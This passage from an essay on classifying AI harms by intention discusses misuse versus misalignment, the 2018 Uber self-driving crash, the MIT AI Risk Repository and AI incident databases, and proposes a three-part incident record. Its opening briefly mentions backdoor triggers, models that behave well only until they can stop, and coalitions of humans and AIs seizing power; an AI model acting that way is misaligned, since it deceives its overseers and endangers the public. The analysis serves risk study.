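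Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps as well, because monitoring AI systems needs much of the same infrastructure as monitoring users. Researchers also have to find the unusual inputs that would radically change a model's behaviour, whether an attacker has planted a hidden trigger or the model is behaving well only until it has an opportunity to stop.

Ngo argues that for governments, it matters more who the actors are and how much power they have. The fear that terrorists will build bioweapons is a reason not to release powerful models openly. But a state that wants bioweapons will have such models anyway, so open release might help the defenders more. A misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo would therefore look for *misaligned coalitions*, groups of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately.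 It would usually not matter whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

Shah and colleagues also group risks by the precautions they need but, contrary to Ngo, conclude that the precautions against bad human actors differ significantly from those against bad AI actors. Their lists partly support Ngo, because monitoring and access limits appear under both misuse and misalignment. But the lists also differ, since teaching a model to refuse harmful requests mainly defends against users, and finding ways to supervise work that humans can't easily check mainly defends against the model.

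The proposal makes good sense for people trying to stop an attack that is already under way. Afterwards, though, an investigator most needs to know about the first step. If a man told an agent to break into a bank, he had an aim, and he is the obvious person to question. If the agent broke in while carrying out a harmless request, the investigator should find out what its designers had foreseen. The idea of a misaligned coalition doesn't help with the video app, because the company behind it isn't trying to seize power.

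### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, published its preliminary findings that May. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. With 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. It could not, because Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Uber told the board it did this to reduce erratic driving. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but the system was not designed to alert the operator.

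At that speed a car covers about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can. Emergency braking might therefore have prevented the collision, and would at least have made it much less violent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the stronger claim that the car detected her early enough to avoid the crash.

They also give a less flattering explanation, that the brake was off because engineers feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They say the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. This account doesn't come from the safety board, but it is compatible with what Uber told the board, since a car that keeps braking for no reason both drives erratically and looks bad.

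*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) concentrates on how Uber supervised its operators. The operator had been looking at her phone. Managers could review how operators behaved on their trips, but the board found that "they rarely did so". The board's final report gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and treated Uber's failings, which it traced to the company's safety culture, as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe incorrectly present Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

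People who work on AI risk have disagreed about whether to call this crash an accident. Some object that engineers who switch off an emergency brake must realise they are probably making the car less safe. On this view, the engineers decided to put appearances ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that their jobs left them no choice. Others reply that "accident" is partly right, because the crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives.

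Raji and Dobbe object to defining an accident as a departure from what the designer intended. They argue that Uber was in effect testing an unfinished product in public, so everyone involved should have expected it to fail at times. In their view, the important failures were in the precautions around it. They add that researchers too readily assume designers are benevolent, when companies sometimes knowingly pursue priorities that conflict with other people's well-being. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They doubt that Netflix would have compromised so willingly if the law had not protected those records.

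The woman's death was neither one of Uber's aims nor a means to one. Uber deliberately disabled the brake to make driving smoother, but nothing published suggests that anyone was practically certain this would kill someone. The people who disabled it were reckless if they knew they were taking a serious and unjustified risk, or negligent if they failed to think about the risk properly. Calling the death an "accident" doesn't distinguish recklessness from negligence.

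Calling the crash "structural" doesn't settle how to classify it either. The pressure on the engineers helps explain their decision, but a different decision might have saved her life, so a single person could have changed the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim otherwise. They use the crash to show, correctly, how incentives can contribute to what looks like a purely technical failure.

### How databases record intention

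MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks that other people have written about. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers could classify 1,480 of them by cause, including whether the risk was intentional.

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
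| Other | The document is unclear, or the risk could be either | 30% |

These definitions depend on what someone *expected*, so a known side effect counts as intentional. If the decision-makers had read the survey, the sleep problem would be an intentional harm under this scheme but an accident under the "unintended" definition from 2016. Combining figures from sources that use the two schemes would therefore mean adding up different things.

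The intention may belong to the AI rather than a designer. The repository separately records whether a human or an AI caused each risk, and it classifies 5% of the risks as caused intentionally by an AI after release. The percentages reflect what authors choose to write about, not how often people mean to do harm.

The AI Incident Database collects events reported to have happened. It held 1,460 of them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026). The OECD's monitor, which groups news reports, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated, so its editors can add an entry without deciding what anyone intended. Even so, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) remarks that defining an AI incident raises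 basic questions of "semantics, values, and law".

Researchers can code incidents for intention themselves. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two of them coded whether each harm was intentional and whether its main source was human or technical. They practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The team found that malicious use was a common cause, unlike in earlier research on AI incidents more broadly.

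Li and her co-authors point out that both collections treat an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually are unlikely to appear. The video app's sleep problem might never get an entry, whereas a fake video of a politician would get one within days. Counts based on these databases may therefore overstate the share of harm that somebody wanted.

Evidence on how consistently people and models code incidents is often reported as Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used two Claude models to code 1,901 incidents. The kappa between them was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. On a sample of 100 incidents, the kappa between the larger model and a human coder was 0.92.

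*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for the kind of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed, so the findings about failures are presented as provisional. None of these scores measures agreement about the designers' intentions, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally tested whether independent users would apply their labels consistently. Coders working from news reports would probably not agree more about what a company intended than about how its product failed.

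### A record in three parts

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the label and recording three things about each outcome: whether it was an aim, a means or a side effect; who expected it, when, and how sure they were; and what they did once they knew.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records about AI agents, already separates some of this information, with different fields for how an incident came about, whether it hurt anyone and how people responded, plus a flag for cases where the agent's causal role is debatable. Readers can therefore tell a failed attack from a safety test that hurt someone, even if both came to light in the same way.

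For the video app, suppose the product manager and the board hadn't seen the survey when the company released version B, but later read it, kept version B and turned down version C. The record would look like this.

| Outcome of version B | Aim | Foresight at release | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units more per user per day | Aim | The board expected it | Kept it |
| 6 more minutes of viewing after midnight | Means, for the product manager | The product manager knew, the board did not | Kept it |
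| Serious sleep problem for 50,000 people | Side effect | The engineer knew the rate, the others did not | Read the survey, kept version B and refused version C |

Each entry needs a date, because a side effect can later become a means, as it did when the company kept version B to sell sleeping tablets. The earlier entry would still be correct for the day of the release.

Some entries will have to be "not known", preferably with a note of what evidence is missing. This is better than the repository's "other", which covers both unclear documents and risks that could be either intentional or unintentional. For most incidents in a public database, the company's response will be the easiest entry to fill in, since companies usually withdraw or change a product publicly. A company's aims and test results tend to stay private unless a lawsuit or leak reveals them, and an editor with only a news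 report should leave those entries blank.

The record also takes longer to fill in than a label and is harder to count. A safety team that only needs to know whom to send a problem to can reasonably keep using "misuse" or "misalignment". But a single label can describe only one of the parties involved. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, the theft is the fraudster's aim but a side effect for the chatbot's developer, which may have foreseen it in detail and done little to prevent it. "Misuse" describes only the fraudster's part, so the record needs a separate row for the developer.
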